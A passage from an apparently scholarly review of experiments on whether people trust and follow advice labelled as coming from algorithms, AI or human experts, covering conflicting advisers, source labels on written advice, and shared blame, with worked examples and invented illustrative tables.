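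Beliefs about learning offer a different reason. People may think that a human will notice his mistake and adjust, while a program will repeat it because someone wrote its rules in advance. An error then says more about a machine's future than about a person's. But so does a success, and this makes the explanation more interesting than a simple prejudice. Suppose someone expects 60% accuracy from both advisers, but holds that opinion of the person as firmly as if she had already seen ten of his answers, and of the machine as if she had seen only two. Her expectation after some new answers is

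expected accuracy = (starting accuracy × answers it counts for + new correct answers) ÷ (answers it counts for + new answers)

| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| After four correct answers | 71% | 87% |
| After one error | 67% | 74% |

Her estimate of the machine rises faster and falls further than her estimate of the human, much as in the lemonade game, although she has no bias against machines. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that people may see language models as more deterministic than humans and therefore treat their past behaviour as a better guide. In the calculation, however, the machine is still ahead after its error, whereas the two advisers ended up level in the game. Players may have given a miss of ten cups more weight than the calculation gives a single error, or they may have marked the algorithm down more than its record justified.

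Adoption of the algorithm's advice rose by 11 points in the two days after the drop, while adoption of the human's rose by 2. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people thought the algorithm was bound to repeat its mistakes, since that belief should also have made them slow to return to it. The experiments didn't ask participants whether they thought the adviser could learn, and they might well answer differently for a program with fixed rules than for a chatbot that apologises and changes its answer.

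Machine errors may also be easier to see. A program's forecast is recorded as a number, while a colleague can hedge his advice or explain afterwards what he meant. This could make people harsher toward machines in the workplace even if they judged every error they noticed by the same standard. But it can't explain the sharper fall in the lemonade game, where the failure was equally plain under both labels. It also can't explain the fourth experiment of Jones and colleagues, in which people thought the helpful humans and the helpful model had been wrong about equally often but rated only the model as more reliable for its good record.

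## When a human and a machine give conflicting advice

In some experiments, participants see conflicting advice from a human and a machine, and the researcher records whose advice they follow. When participants have only one adviser and doubt the advice, they can rely only on their own judgment.

Comparing how often people follow a human or a machine is fair only if neither adviser has the better option. Suppose an officer recommends a northern route, a program recommends a southern one, and 70% of people go north. They may trust officers more, or the northern route may look safer. To find out, the researcher swaps the recommendations for half the participants. Suppose only 40% of that half go north when the program recommends it, so 60% still follow the officer. Across both versions, an average of 65% follow the officer and 35% follow the program, a difference of 30 points. Without the swap,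 the difference would have been 40 points, 10 of them due to the appeal of the northern route.

A preference for the content of advice can easily be mistaken for a preference for its source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants ranked three pieces of financial advice, written in the styles of an AI, an expert and an online community. 47.4% of them ranked the expert style first. The figure was 47.8% among participants who saw no source labels, which suggests that the preference came from the content rather than from respect for experts.

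### Why a direct contrast may enlarge the label effect

Suppose a student has no idea whether a slide contains a soldier. She thinks that a human observer is right 80% of the time and a program 75%, whether or not a soldier is present, and that their errors are independent. If she has only one of these advisers, she does best to accept its answer, whether it is the observer or the program. If she has both and they disagree, the probability that the observer is right is only 57% (odds of 4 to 3), but she still does best to follow the observer every time. The same small difference in belief therefore produces a label effect of zero when she has one adviser and 100 percentage points when she has two who disagree.

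Seeing both labels at once may also draw participants' attention to them or let participants guess what the researcher is studying. That may be why the label mattered in Önkal's second stock-forecasting study only when people had one adviser with each label. In Bogert's second crowd-counting experiment, people saw both labels and showed no significant preference on easy pictures, but the two sources in that experiment could never contradict each other.

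The closest thing to a direct test is the pilot study in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), which used no labels. It compared a New York Times ethics columnist's answers to readers' dilemmas with answers from the language model GPT-4. People who rated one answer at a time found the model's answers 0.11 points more useful on a seven-point scale, which is not a significant difference. Others saw both answers and chose the model's 57% of the time, which is significantly more than half.

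The 57% share is compatible with the results of the separate ratings. If usefulness follows a normal curve for each source, a 57% share corresponds to a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, and the separate ratings could not rule out a difference of up to 0.30. The ratings may only have been less precise, so the contrast did not necessarily bring out the preference.

In the main experiment, everyone who saw advice saw both answers. People chose the model's answer 53.7% of the time without labels and 46.8% with true labels. The texts were the same, so their quality can't explain the drop of 7 points. If false labels had moved choices equally far the other way, the difference between a human and an AI label on the same text would have been about 14 points. Nobody judged a labelled answer on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing both answers enlarged the effect. The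 rankings in *Trustworthy FinAInce* did not differ significantly between label conditions, but with about 95 people in each, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

### Choosing a route for a convoy

Several experiments use a simulation called Convoy Leader, in which a participant picks a route for a military convoy through a hostile city. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2011), 40 people received guidance from a human aid and information from an automated map, in scenarios with a low, moderate or high risk of attack. People followed the human less when the risk was higher. Their stated intentions to rely on the human and on the map did not differ.

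Lyons and Stokes suggest that people turned to the automation when more was at stake, but a participant who rejected the human's route may not have taken the map's, since a later version of the task, which used the same materials, had a third route that neither source recommended. The researchers also raised the risk by making the routes more dangerous. If the map displayed those dangers, as it did in the later version, people in the high-risk scenario could see more reasons to doubt the human.

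The later version comes from Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*. They had in mind a 2002 collision between a passenger jet and a cargo plane. Automated systems had told one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but the second pilot ignored the system because an air traffic controller had told him to descend.

Pearson and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment because its sample was small and the human's recommendations may not have been consistent across scenarios. In their own experiment, 126 students each made one choice of route. A map showed past bomb sites and enemy territory, so it favoured the route with the fewest dangers. An intelligence officer recommended a different route in a 30-second video. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant.

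Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, which seems to contradict Lyons and Stokes. But Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and observed choices, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked students, after they had chosen, how risky the situation was. Their answers could reflect temperament, or how seriously they took the story. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016), a second account of the experiment, reports that students who perceived more risk rated the officer higher on benevolence and integrity as well as ability. This makes such an explanation more plausible, because danger in a city is no reason to think an officer means well.

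Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether an automated tool deserves trust takes effort, which a busy person can't spare. The workload questionnaire had low reliability in this experiment (0.49, where 1 is perfect), so the finding needs confirmation. The explanation may also have little to do with automation, because a map drawn by a colleague would take as much effort to read.

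Even a strong preference for the officer would not have been a label effect, because he stated his recommendation aloud, while students had to work one out from the map. Pearson and colleagues say that the map was "not true automation". They describe no version in which the officer and the map exchanged routes. With these materials, a swap would have meant redrawing the map, which would have changed the evidence.

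*Leading the Convoy* compares the same 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. The military participants reported less risk and less workload. They also chose the third route significantly more often, but the difference would not have met the researchers' threshold for significance if one fewer of them had chosen it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the officer or the map.

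The researchers count choosing the third route as relying on one's own reasoning. But the map displayed its evidence, so an experienced soldier could have relied heavily on the map and still disagreed with the researchers about which route it favoured. With that reservation, the result resembles Logg's finding that national security professionals discounted advice from both people and algorithms.

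### How much expertise offsets a human label

*Who's the real expert here?* varied each adviser's pedigree in the convoy task, using descriptions modelled on those in Madhavan's luggage research. Two hundred people each made eight decisions, and the human and automated advisers disagreed on two of them. People leaned toward the human unless the machine had a far greater pedigree.

Giving one adviser more expertise than the other helps measure a label effect by showing how large a difference in expertise cancels it. In this experiment, being human made up for some disadvantage in expertise but not a large one. Each adviser's expertise was either high or low, so the experiment can't identify the level in between at which people would switch.

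In the convoy task, people trusted the human more than the machine even when the two had similar pedigrees. Madhavan's luggage screeners, who each had only one adviser, relied more on a novice machine than on a novice human. Comparing the two advisers directly may have caused this reversal, but so may the change of task. People might think that planning a route past insurgents, unlike finding a knife in a bag, requires a sense of what an enemy will do.

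### When people ignore both advisers

In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues (2015) gave people an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants heavily underused both sources of advice.

If two advisers disagree but are equally accurate and make independent errors, their answers cancel out, and a person is right to ignore both and keep her own view. Disuse is clearer when the advisers agree with each other against her, or when one of them is much better than the other. It is also harder to measure in a yes-or-no task, because any answer matches one of two opposed advisers, so a match doesn't show that she followed anyone. The third convoy route avoids this problem by letting people reject both.

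Among Merritt's participants who used the advice, those who liked the automation more than the human shifted their reliance toward it during the first half of the task. Later, neither relative liking nor relative trust significantly predicted whose advice they used. Liking may matter most at the start, when people know little else about the advisers, and lose its influence once they have seen how the advisers perform. The weaker later result could also reflect a small sample, since the analysis excluded everyone who had ignored the advice.

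### Stated trust and actual choice

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for choices in this design, because a choice depends on the difference between a person's trust in the two sources. Someone who rates the human 6 out of 7 and the machine 5 has reason to follow the human, and so does someone who rates them 3 and 2, despite trusting the human much less. Pearson and colleagues used different questionnaires for the officer and the map, so they could not easily compare the students' trust in the two.

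Stated intentions have the same weakness. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people opposite recommendations for a stock, side by side. Half saw an algorithm recommend buying and a group of analysts recommend selling, and the other half saw the reverse. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to follow was 3.98 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts. Based on the published figures, this small difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

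But people who were more inclined to follow the algorithm were also more inclined to follow the analysts (a correlation of 0.37), even though following both would mean buying and selling the same stock. The ratings must partly have measured a general readiness to take investment advice. In line with this, people who were more willing to take risks scored higher on both.

Pal and colleagues also found that participants with a more favourable attitude to either source had a stronger intention to follow it. Participants answered the attitude and intention questions in one sitting, and the wording was similar. One attitude item was that algorithm-based recommendation systems are "a good idea", and one intention item was about wanting to follow the algorithm's recommendation. A strong correlation between such answers is weak evidence of what people would do with their money, and Pal and colleagues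 did not ask participants to invest.

The experiments that did record choices differ in how well attitudes predicted them. In the pedigree experiment, trust strongly predicted whose route people took. In Lyons and Stokes's experiment, behaviour changed with risk, but stated intentions did not differ between the sources. In the X-ray task, the link between attitudes and choices disappeared. This may be because the pedigree descriptions created large differences in trust, which are more likely than a slight preference to decide a choice.

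### People who have only one aid

Someone who prefers an officer to a map may still follow the map faithfully when no officer is available, because the alternative is then her own judgment, which she may trust even less. A preference for human advice in a conflict is therefore not evidence that people underuse machines, nor is a preference for the machine evidence that they would follow it when it is wrong.

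When two advisers disagree, a person can tell that at least one of them is wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions alongside AI recommendations, cites earlier work suggesting that conflict between advisers can improve decisions by reducing blind trust in any one of them. A person with a single aid doesn't get this warning and can save effort by agreeing at once. She may well make more commission errors than someone who must choose between two answers, even if the two people have the same opinion of the machine.

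The convoy experiments can't settle this because they recorded whose route people took, not how often wrong advice misled them. A better test would randomly assign people to get advice from a program, a colleague or both, and give some of them wrong advice. The researcher could then check whether people who reject the program's wrong answers when a colleague disagrees are any less likely to accept the same answers when only the program advises them.

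## Written advice with true, false or missing source labels

The wording of written advice gives readers an idea of who wrote it, while a numerical estimate such as 163 pounds looks the same whether a person or a program produced it. An anecdote suggests a person, and tidy if-then sentences suggest a chatbot. If researchers put a human label and a machine label on the same paragraph, readers may find one label harder to believe than the other.

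Some readers doubt a source label because of how the text is written. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) told different groups that the same online comments came from a human, an AI or a mixture. Some people in the human-label group suspected an AI because the comments seemed too polished, while typing errors and emotional language led some in the AI-label group to suspect a human.

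If each source wrote its own advice, the content and quality would differ as well as the label. Leaving out the label doesn't help, because readers guess at the source and may guess wrong. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which people could not tell a language model's medical answers from a doctor's.

### Crossing writing style with source label

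A better solution is to write the same advice in several styles and show each style under every label. The invented figures below are average ratings out of 7 for financial advice.

| Style of the text | Labelled AI | Labelled financial planner | Labelled online community |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Financial planner | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Online community | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

A researcher who used only true labels would see three of these nine figures: 5.0 for the AI, 5.5 for the planner and 5.0 for the community. These figures combine the effects of the writing and the label. The AI and the community tie because readers prefer the community's writing by 0.1 but mark it down by 0.1 for its label. Comparing the two styles under the same label shows that 0.3 of the planner's 0.5 lead over the AI comes from the writing, and comparing the two labels on the same text shows that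 the other 0.2 comes from the label.

The other six figures require false labels, so the design depends on deceiving people. Adding a group with no labels shows whether people respond to the styles when they aren't told the source.

In this grid, the planner label adds 0.2 to every text. If it added 0.4 to the AI's text and nothing to the planner's, style and label would interact, and the label effect would depend on which text the researcher had chosen. An ordinary label experiment uses only one text style, so it can't detect such an interaction.

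### Financial advice in three styles

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) ran an experiment with 285 people in the United States for *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. Each person read about four money decisions, such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy a laptop, and rated one piece of advice on each. The advice was written in the style of an AI, an expert or a peer, with the same facts, figures and recommendation in all three versions. Of the participants, 100 saw true source labels, 93 saw false ones and 92 saw none.

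*Trustworthy FinAInce*, by the same researchers, reports an identical sample, with the same average age (39.76) and the same numbers of men and women. The two papers therefore analyse one experiment, so their agreement is not a replication.

Without labels, people rated the planner-style text above the AI-style text on 8 of 10 measures. The lead was about half a point out of 7 for how well the advice fitted the person's situation (d = 0.60, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and a third of a point for overall quality (d = 0.35). Across all the label groups, the planner-style text was rated higher on 9 of the 10 measures.

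Labels had less consistent effects. AI-style text scored higher for fit and quality with a planner label than with no label (d = 0.47 for each), but Kapadia and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as descriptive. The comparison also overstates the advantage of a planner label over an AI label, because the AI label raised the same text's ratings too, by 0.40 for fit and 0.31 for quality, though the increase in quality was not significant. The difference between the two labels is therefore only about 0.07 for fit and 0.16 for quality, and even this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different analyses. If the researchers used their two sets of false labels equally often, only about 46 people can have seen AI-style text under the planner label, too few to reliably detect such small differences.

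*Trustworthy FinAInce* compares the labels across all three styles. Compared with no label, the planner label made the source seem more knowledgeable by 0.23 standard deviations, while the AI label's increase of 0.05 was not statistically significant. Style had more influence than the labels on how clear and relevant people found the advice.

The two papers appear to disagree about whether style and label interact. Kapadia and colleagues report two interactions, including one in which false labels reduced the planner style's lead on fit. But their table contains 40 interaction estimates, and about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone.

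Their grouping of labels as true, false or missing can also create an apparent interaction where none exists. A false label can credit AI-style text to a planner, which raises its standing, but it can only lower the standing of planner-style text. In the invented grid, each label has the same effect on every text. Yet AI-style text averages 5.05 under its two false labels and planner-style text averages 5.25, so the planner style's lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2.

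*Trustworthy FinAInce* groups the ratings by the label people saw, which avoids this problem, and finds no significant interaction between style and label on any of seven outcomes (all p > 0.29). This is the better analysis, but it could have missed an interaction. It combines fit with readability and clarity, which could hide an effect on fit alone, and 285 people are too few to rule out a moderate interaction.

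The preference for planner-style text may not apply to real planners and chatbots. ChatGPT wrote the AI version of each text, and the researchers rewrote it by hand in the other two styles. Readers may have preferred the rewritten text just because someone had edited it. The AI style was also more formal than real AI advice. It contained no contractions, while the real AI texts the researchers collected for comparison had 1.15 per 100 words. On a scale of formality, those real AI texts scored 0.53 and real planners' texts scored 0.73, while the corresponding styles in the experiment scored 0.82 and 0.80.

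The researchers also didn't keep the content completely fixed. Three people who checked the texts agreed that the facts and recommendations matched, but in five of the eight sets they noticed extra information that might matter, mostly in the community version. Anecdotes make advice sound like a forum post, but they also give readers another reason to accept it.

### Human labels and overlooked fallacies

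Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically, because readers distinguished the AI and planner styles on two measures under that label but mainly on readability under the planner label. This evidence is weak because the difference in readability was larger under the planner label (d = 0.57) than under the AI label (d = 0.49).

Nahar and colleagues provide a better test because 16 of the 32 comments they used contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of the comments, which were about news stories, from 1 to 5. Each person saw either the same label on every comment or no labels.

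| Source label | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

People rated fallacious comments 0.82 points higher under the human label than under the AI label, but they did not rate sound comments higher. A general preference for human authors should have raised both ratings. In signal detection terms, the human label made people less sensitive to the difference between good and bad reasoning, which differs from lowering their criterion for calling a comment logical.

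Less checking would explain this pattern, because a sound comment seems sound whether or not the reader examines it closely. Consistent with this, people who saw either of the labels that named a human first took about 25 minutes, while the others took about 28. These times are only indirect evidence, since the experiment did not control how long people spent on each comment.

At the end, 82.2% of participants correctly identified their source condition. In the "AI with human assistance" condition, 67.3% did so, as some people confused it with "human with AI assistance". The difference in ratings of fallacies remained when the researchers excluded those who answered wrongly. Some of those who answered correctly may still have doubted the label, given the suspicions about polished comments and typing errors.

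Fallacious comments received similar ratings with an AI label and with no label. In the financial experiment, too, the AI label did not differ significantly from no label on any of the four appraisals of the advice and its source. The human label may therefore have raised ratings, rather than the AI label lowering them. Or people may have assumed by 2026 that unlabelled text came from an AI, so both groups thought they were judging a machine's work.

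People's stated preferences about labels are a poor guide to what labels do. In the fallacy experiment, 461 of the 505 participants ranked comments with no stated source last, although the group without a label showed the largest difference between sound and fallacious comments. In the financial experiment, only 7% said the displayed source had influenced their ranking of the texts.

The results of the fallacy experiment may not generalise to advice. Participants had no decision to make, and they had read in the instructions that the study was about deceptive arguments. People reading ordinary advice have less warning, so they might check it less carefully, whatever its label.

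### Judging the author and judging the advice

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people scenarios in which patients received medical advice. The advice was identical, but its label named a human physician, an AI or both. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label named an AI, alone or with a physician, and said they were less willing to follow it.

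The physician's involvement did not remove the penalty, but readers of the news comments treated "human with AI assistance" much like "human". The wording may explain the difference, because "Human + AI" doesn't indicate whose ideas they were. Participants in the fallacy experiment took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined.

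Reis and colleagues compared an AI with a qualified physician, so their result could reflect respect for medical training. *Me vs. the machine* (2025) avoids this problem. In one of its studies, people read advice from ChatGPT with either a true label or a false one attributing it to another online worker. With the ChatGPT label, people found the advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and recommended relying on it less.

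This is the opposite of the usual result in estimation tasks, where people rely more on advice from a machine than from an ordinary person. The human adviser's credentials therefore can't explain every case of algorithm aversion. Perhaps people want written advice to come from someone's own experience, which matters less when they are guessing a stranger's weight.

Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI’s competence but not its advice*, asked 3,308 Americans about the author and the advice separately in four studies. The topics ranged from societal problems to personal challenges. People who knew an AI had written the advice thought its author less competent, but they didn't rate the content lower and were no less willing to share or follow it. The AI was ChatGPT 3.5, according to emlyon business school, where Jörling is a professor.

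A reader can reasonably think little of an author but well of the text. People who receive only a number have to judge it largely by its source, but if they read an argument, they can also judge the reasons. The more they learn from those reasons, the less the source should matter. However, judging an argument takes effort, and the fallacy experiment suggests that people make less effort when they think the author is human.

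*Me vs. the machine* is harder to reconcile with Böhm and colleagues' study, because its participants did rate the advice itself lower. The two studies may differ because of their topics or the way they asked about the advice. Growing familiarity with AI doesn't explain the conflict, since Böhm and colleagues found that good experiences with AI advice increased people's preference for it, which should have made the later study's penalty smaller.

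The content of advice can also matter more than its label. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible and more worth taking when the label named a licensed nurse than when it named either of two AI sources. But whether the advice seemed intuitive mattered more, for all three sources. People found counterintuitive advice less credible, particularly when the risk was high. Judging advice by whether it seems intuitive protects people from strange recommendations, but not from wrong ones that sound sensible, and it can lead them to reject correct advice that surprises them.

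### From ratings to action

People can rate advice lower and still follow it. Suppose people follow advice when their opinion of it is above some threshold, opinions are normally distributed, and a machine label lowers everyone's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations. The label's effect on how many people follow the advice then depends on how many would have followed it without the label.

| Would follow under a human label | Would follow under a machine label | Difference |
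|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| 84% | 79% | 5 points |
| 98% | 97% | 1 point |

The same change in ratings could therefore affect behaviour noticeably or hardly at all. When the advice is obviously good, nearly everyone follows it, even people who think less of its author.

Asking people what they intend to do doesn't solve this problem. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, a model based mainly on people's other ratings of the advice explained 82.9% of the variation in their intention to follow it, so the intention question must largely have measured the same overall impression as those ratings. Participants were also imagining themselves in someone else's situation, with none of their own money at stake.

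In Gaube's X-ray experiment, the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of written advice but had no detectable effect on their diagnoses. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the AI label would protect radiologists from errors.

More recent experiments each lack something needed to test this with prose. Nahar's participants could misjudge a comment's logic, but they only rated it. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, students changed their answers after a language model produced arguments for wrong ones, but the researchers did not vary the label. Meincke's participants chose between labelled answers to ethical dilemmas, which had no agreed solution. Nahar and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues, whose title states that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects. Changing one's mind is closer to action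 than giving a rating, but it doesn't show whether the reader made a mistake.

Unless an experiment includes some wrong advice, researchers can't tell whether a lower rating for AI-labelled text reflects useful caution or would lead people to ignore good advice. Readers may not notice when advice is wrong. In the experiment that Hedrih describes, people rated a language model's low-accuracy medical answers about as highly as doctors' answers.

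A direct test could ask people to choose the cheaper of two loans after reading a paragraph that recommends one of them. Half the paragraphs would recommend the more expensive loan, and each would be labeled as coming from a financial planner or an AI. Participants would earn more for choosing correctly, and a group without advice would provide the baseline. The label's effect on people's choices would be the difference in how often they followed wrong advice under each label. Writing each wrong recommendation in both a planner's style and an AI's would also show whether a planner's wording misleads people when the label truthfully names an AI.

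## Responsibility and blame as reasons to follow advice

People sometimes follow advice that they think is worse than their own judgment because they can blame the adviser if the decision turns out badly. This motive is separate from anchoring, effort and accuracy, and it could produce a label effect even when a person considers the two advisers equally good.

It is hard to predict which label the motive would favour. A human adviser can apologise, lose their job or pay part of the damages, whereas nobody can punish a program, so its user may be left with all the blame. If so, we would expect people to follow human advice more. Stachowicz and Idzikowska, in *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, cite a suggestion by Aschauer and colleagues that managers may be more willing to share responsibility with a human adviser than with an algorithm.

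But a machine may give people a better excuse than a human adviser does, and if so, they would probably follow its advice more. People tend to think of machines as objective, so it is difficult to accuse a manager who followed one of favouritism. A machine also usually leaves a record of what it recommended. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, cites evidence from Albright that algorithmic recommendations may protect judges' reputations when the judges make visible mistakes.

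### When worse advice costs the decision-maker less

Suppose a manager is right 70% of the time on her own, her adviser is right 60% of the time, and she receives 100 units of blame for every error. If she decides alone, she receives an average of 30 units per decision. If she follows the adviser and still takes all the blame, she receives 40. But if the adviser absorbs 30% of the blame, she receives only 70 units per error, and her average falls to 28. She then receives less blame by following the adviser than by deciding alone, even though the adviser is right less often than she is. The people her decisions affect still suffer 10 more errors in every 100 decisions, however she and the adviser divide the blame.

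She gains by following whenever the adviser absorbs a large enough share:

share of blame absorbed > 1 − (her error rate ÷ the adviser's error rate)

Here the threshold is 1 − 30/40, or 25%. If she expects a human to absorb 30% of the blame and a program 20%, following the human leaves her with 28 and following the program leaves her with 32, so she will follow only the human. If she expects the opposite, she will follow only the program. A modest difference in expected blame therefore produces a large label effect, even though she thinks both advisers are equally accurate.

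In the example, she hands over the decision before seeing the advice. In most label experiments, people can compare the advice with their own view, which makes following it less attractive. If each question has two possible answers and the errors are independent, she and the adviser will disagree on 46 decisions in 100, and she will be right on 28 of those and the adviser on 18. Following the adviser on all 46 would mean 28 errors at 70 each, or 1,960, while keeping her own answers would mean 18 errors at 100 each, or 1,800. Following would be worthwhile only if the adviser took more than 36% of the blame.

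However, people may blame her more for an error if she made it against advice than if she had no advice. If defying the adviser adds 10% to the blame, the total for her own 18 errors is 1,980, and following the advice again gives a slightly lower total.

The cost of 100 could stand for the responsibility she feels, for other people's blame or for legal liability. These can vary separately. For example, a doctor can feel terrible about an error for which no court would hold her liable. Felt responsibility can also influence a decision that nobody else will hear about, while blame and liability matter only if someone can find out what she did.

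### Felt responsibility

The idea that people take advice to share responsibility predates most research on algorithms. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training in a task where some judgments mattered more than others. They then offered advice and stopped giving feedback. Experienced judges took some advice even from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Everyone took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and Harvey and Fischer inferred that they were sharing responsibility when an error would be serious.

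A wish for accuracy does not easily explain that last result, because the weight of advice that minimises error depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are, not on how serious errors are. But people usually give advice too little weight, so the experienced judges may have made the effort to use it properly when errors mattered most. Harvey and Fischer inferred the motive from the pattern of choices, and they compared advisers with different levels of experience rather than people with machines.

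In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people to imagine that they were patients deciding whether to have an operation. Participants were more likely to follow a recommendation from a physician than one from a computer program. They also said that they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it, and this reduction was larger when the recommendation came from the physician. The reduction in responsibility partly mediated the preference for the physician, meaning that it statistically accounted for some of the label effect.

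In a second study, people were more eager to make the decision themselves when the advice came from the program. They also trusted the physician more to make a good recommendation. This difference in trust makes the mediation result hard to interpret, because Promberger and Baron varied the label but not the feeling of responsibility. People who trust a physician may be more likely both to follow the advice and to say that following it would be a relief.

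Trust alone could produce the same result, as some invented figures show. Of 200 people advised by a physician, 160 trust him, and of 200 advised by a program, 100 trust it. People who trust their adviser follow the advice 75% of the time, and the others 25%. Of those who trust their adviser, 80% say that following the advice would relieve them of responsibility, compared with 20% of the others, but this relief does not affect whether anyone follows it.

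| Group (invented figures) | Followed the physician | Followed the program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 130 of 200 (65%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 15 points |
| People who would feel relieved | 98 of 136 (72%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 7 points |
| People who would not | 32 of 64 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 15 points |

The label effect is 15 points overall but averages about 10 points within groups of people who gave the same answer about relief. A mediation analysis would therefore attribute about a third of the effect to relief, even though relief caused none of it. Promberger and Baron's result may still reflect a real influence of responsibility, but it would look much the same if only trust mattered.

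### Regret after bad advice

If a human adviser takes more of the responsibility than a machine does, people should regret a bad decision less when a human advised it. Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying an airline ticket, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, with free advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every decision turned out badly. Some participants read that they had followed the advice and it was wrong, and others that they had rejected it and it would have been right.

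Participants then answered questions about regret, including one about their own responsibility for the outcome. The source of the advice made no difference to regret overall. Among people who had followed wrong advice, regret averaged 4.10 out of 5 for the algorithm and 3.96 for the expert. One would expect a difference in this direction if a human adviser shares the responsibility, but this one is not significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, based on the published standard errors, runs from about −0.05 to +0.33, so the label could still have had a moderate effect.

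Stachowicz and Idzikowska had predicted the opposite, that people would regret following a human more. They reasoned that responsibility may be harder to share with a human, although their own summary of the work they cite for this, by Aschauer and colleagues, suggests the reverse. The general idea of shared blame can easily support either prediction, which is a good reason to want experiments that could rule one out.

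This experiment could not do that. The two questions in the regret score agreed poorly (reliability between 0.26 and 0.51, depending on the story), and participants were rating their feelings about hypothetical losses. They were more willing to use the expert again than the algorithm (3.00 against 2.71 out of 5), but regret did not differ overall, so nothing suggests that regret caused this preference. The preference was also not significantly larger among people who had just followed wrong advice, the comparison relevant to how people treat an adviser after an error.

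### Blame from patients and other observers

Doctors have a reason to follow a decision aid if they expect patients to blame them less for doing so. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, Pezzo and Pezzo (2006) tested whether patients do blame them less. In their second experiment, 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient had come to harm. The doctor had agreed with a computerised decision aid, followed it against his own opinion, rejected its advice, or not used one.

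Participants thought the doctor less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or given in to it than if he had worked without it. They blamed a doctor who defied the aid about as much as one who had worked without it. The medical students were less harsh than the undergraduates, but they accurately predicted how the undergraduates would respond. Doctors' decisions depend on the blame they expect, and these future doctors seemed to know that following an aid would reduce it.

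In Pezzo and Pezzo's first experiment, with 59 undergraduates, people rated a doctor's decision less negatively after a wrong diagnosis if the doctor had used an aid, but also less positively after a correct one. An adviser who takes some of the blame may take some of the credit too. Suppose the manager in the earlier example also earns 100 in credit for every correct decision, and the adviser takes 30% of both credit and blame. Deciding alone would bring her an average of 70 − 30 = 40, and following the adviser would bring 42 − 28 = 14, so she would no longer have any reason to follow the worse adviser. Sharing blame should therefore matter most in jobs where people notice failures and take successes for granted.

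Using a computer diagnostic aid can also make a doctor look less able. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine having a possible ankle fracture or blood clot. They repeated the ankle scenario with 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room. In some versions, the aid came from a prestigious medical center. In another experiment, 131 medical students judged a doctor who used no aid, followed one, or defied one. In all four experiments, people rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability.

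These results are compatible with Pezzo and Pezzo's, because judging a doctor's ability is different from judging fault. A patient may think that a good doctor would not need a computer, and still blame a doctor less for an error if the doctor followed one. The doctor loses esteem with every patient who knows about the aid, but benefits from the reduced blame only after an error.

None of these experiments included a doctor who followed a colleague's advice. Pezzo and Pezzo's results therefore show that following a machine's advice can reduce blame, but not whether it does so more or less than following a person's advice.

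### Being seen to rely on a machine

Almog tested whether people use a machine less when someone will look at how much they used it. He paid 220 people in the United States to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. After each answer, participants saw a recommendation from an AI, which they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. They won a $5 bonus if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. At the end, everyone joined a short video call to learn whether they had won. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

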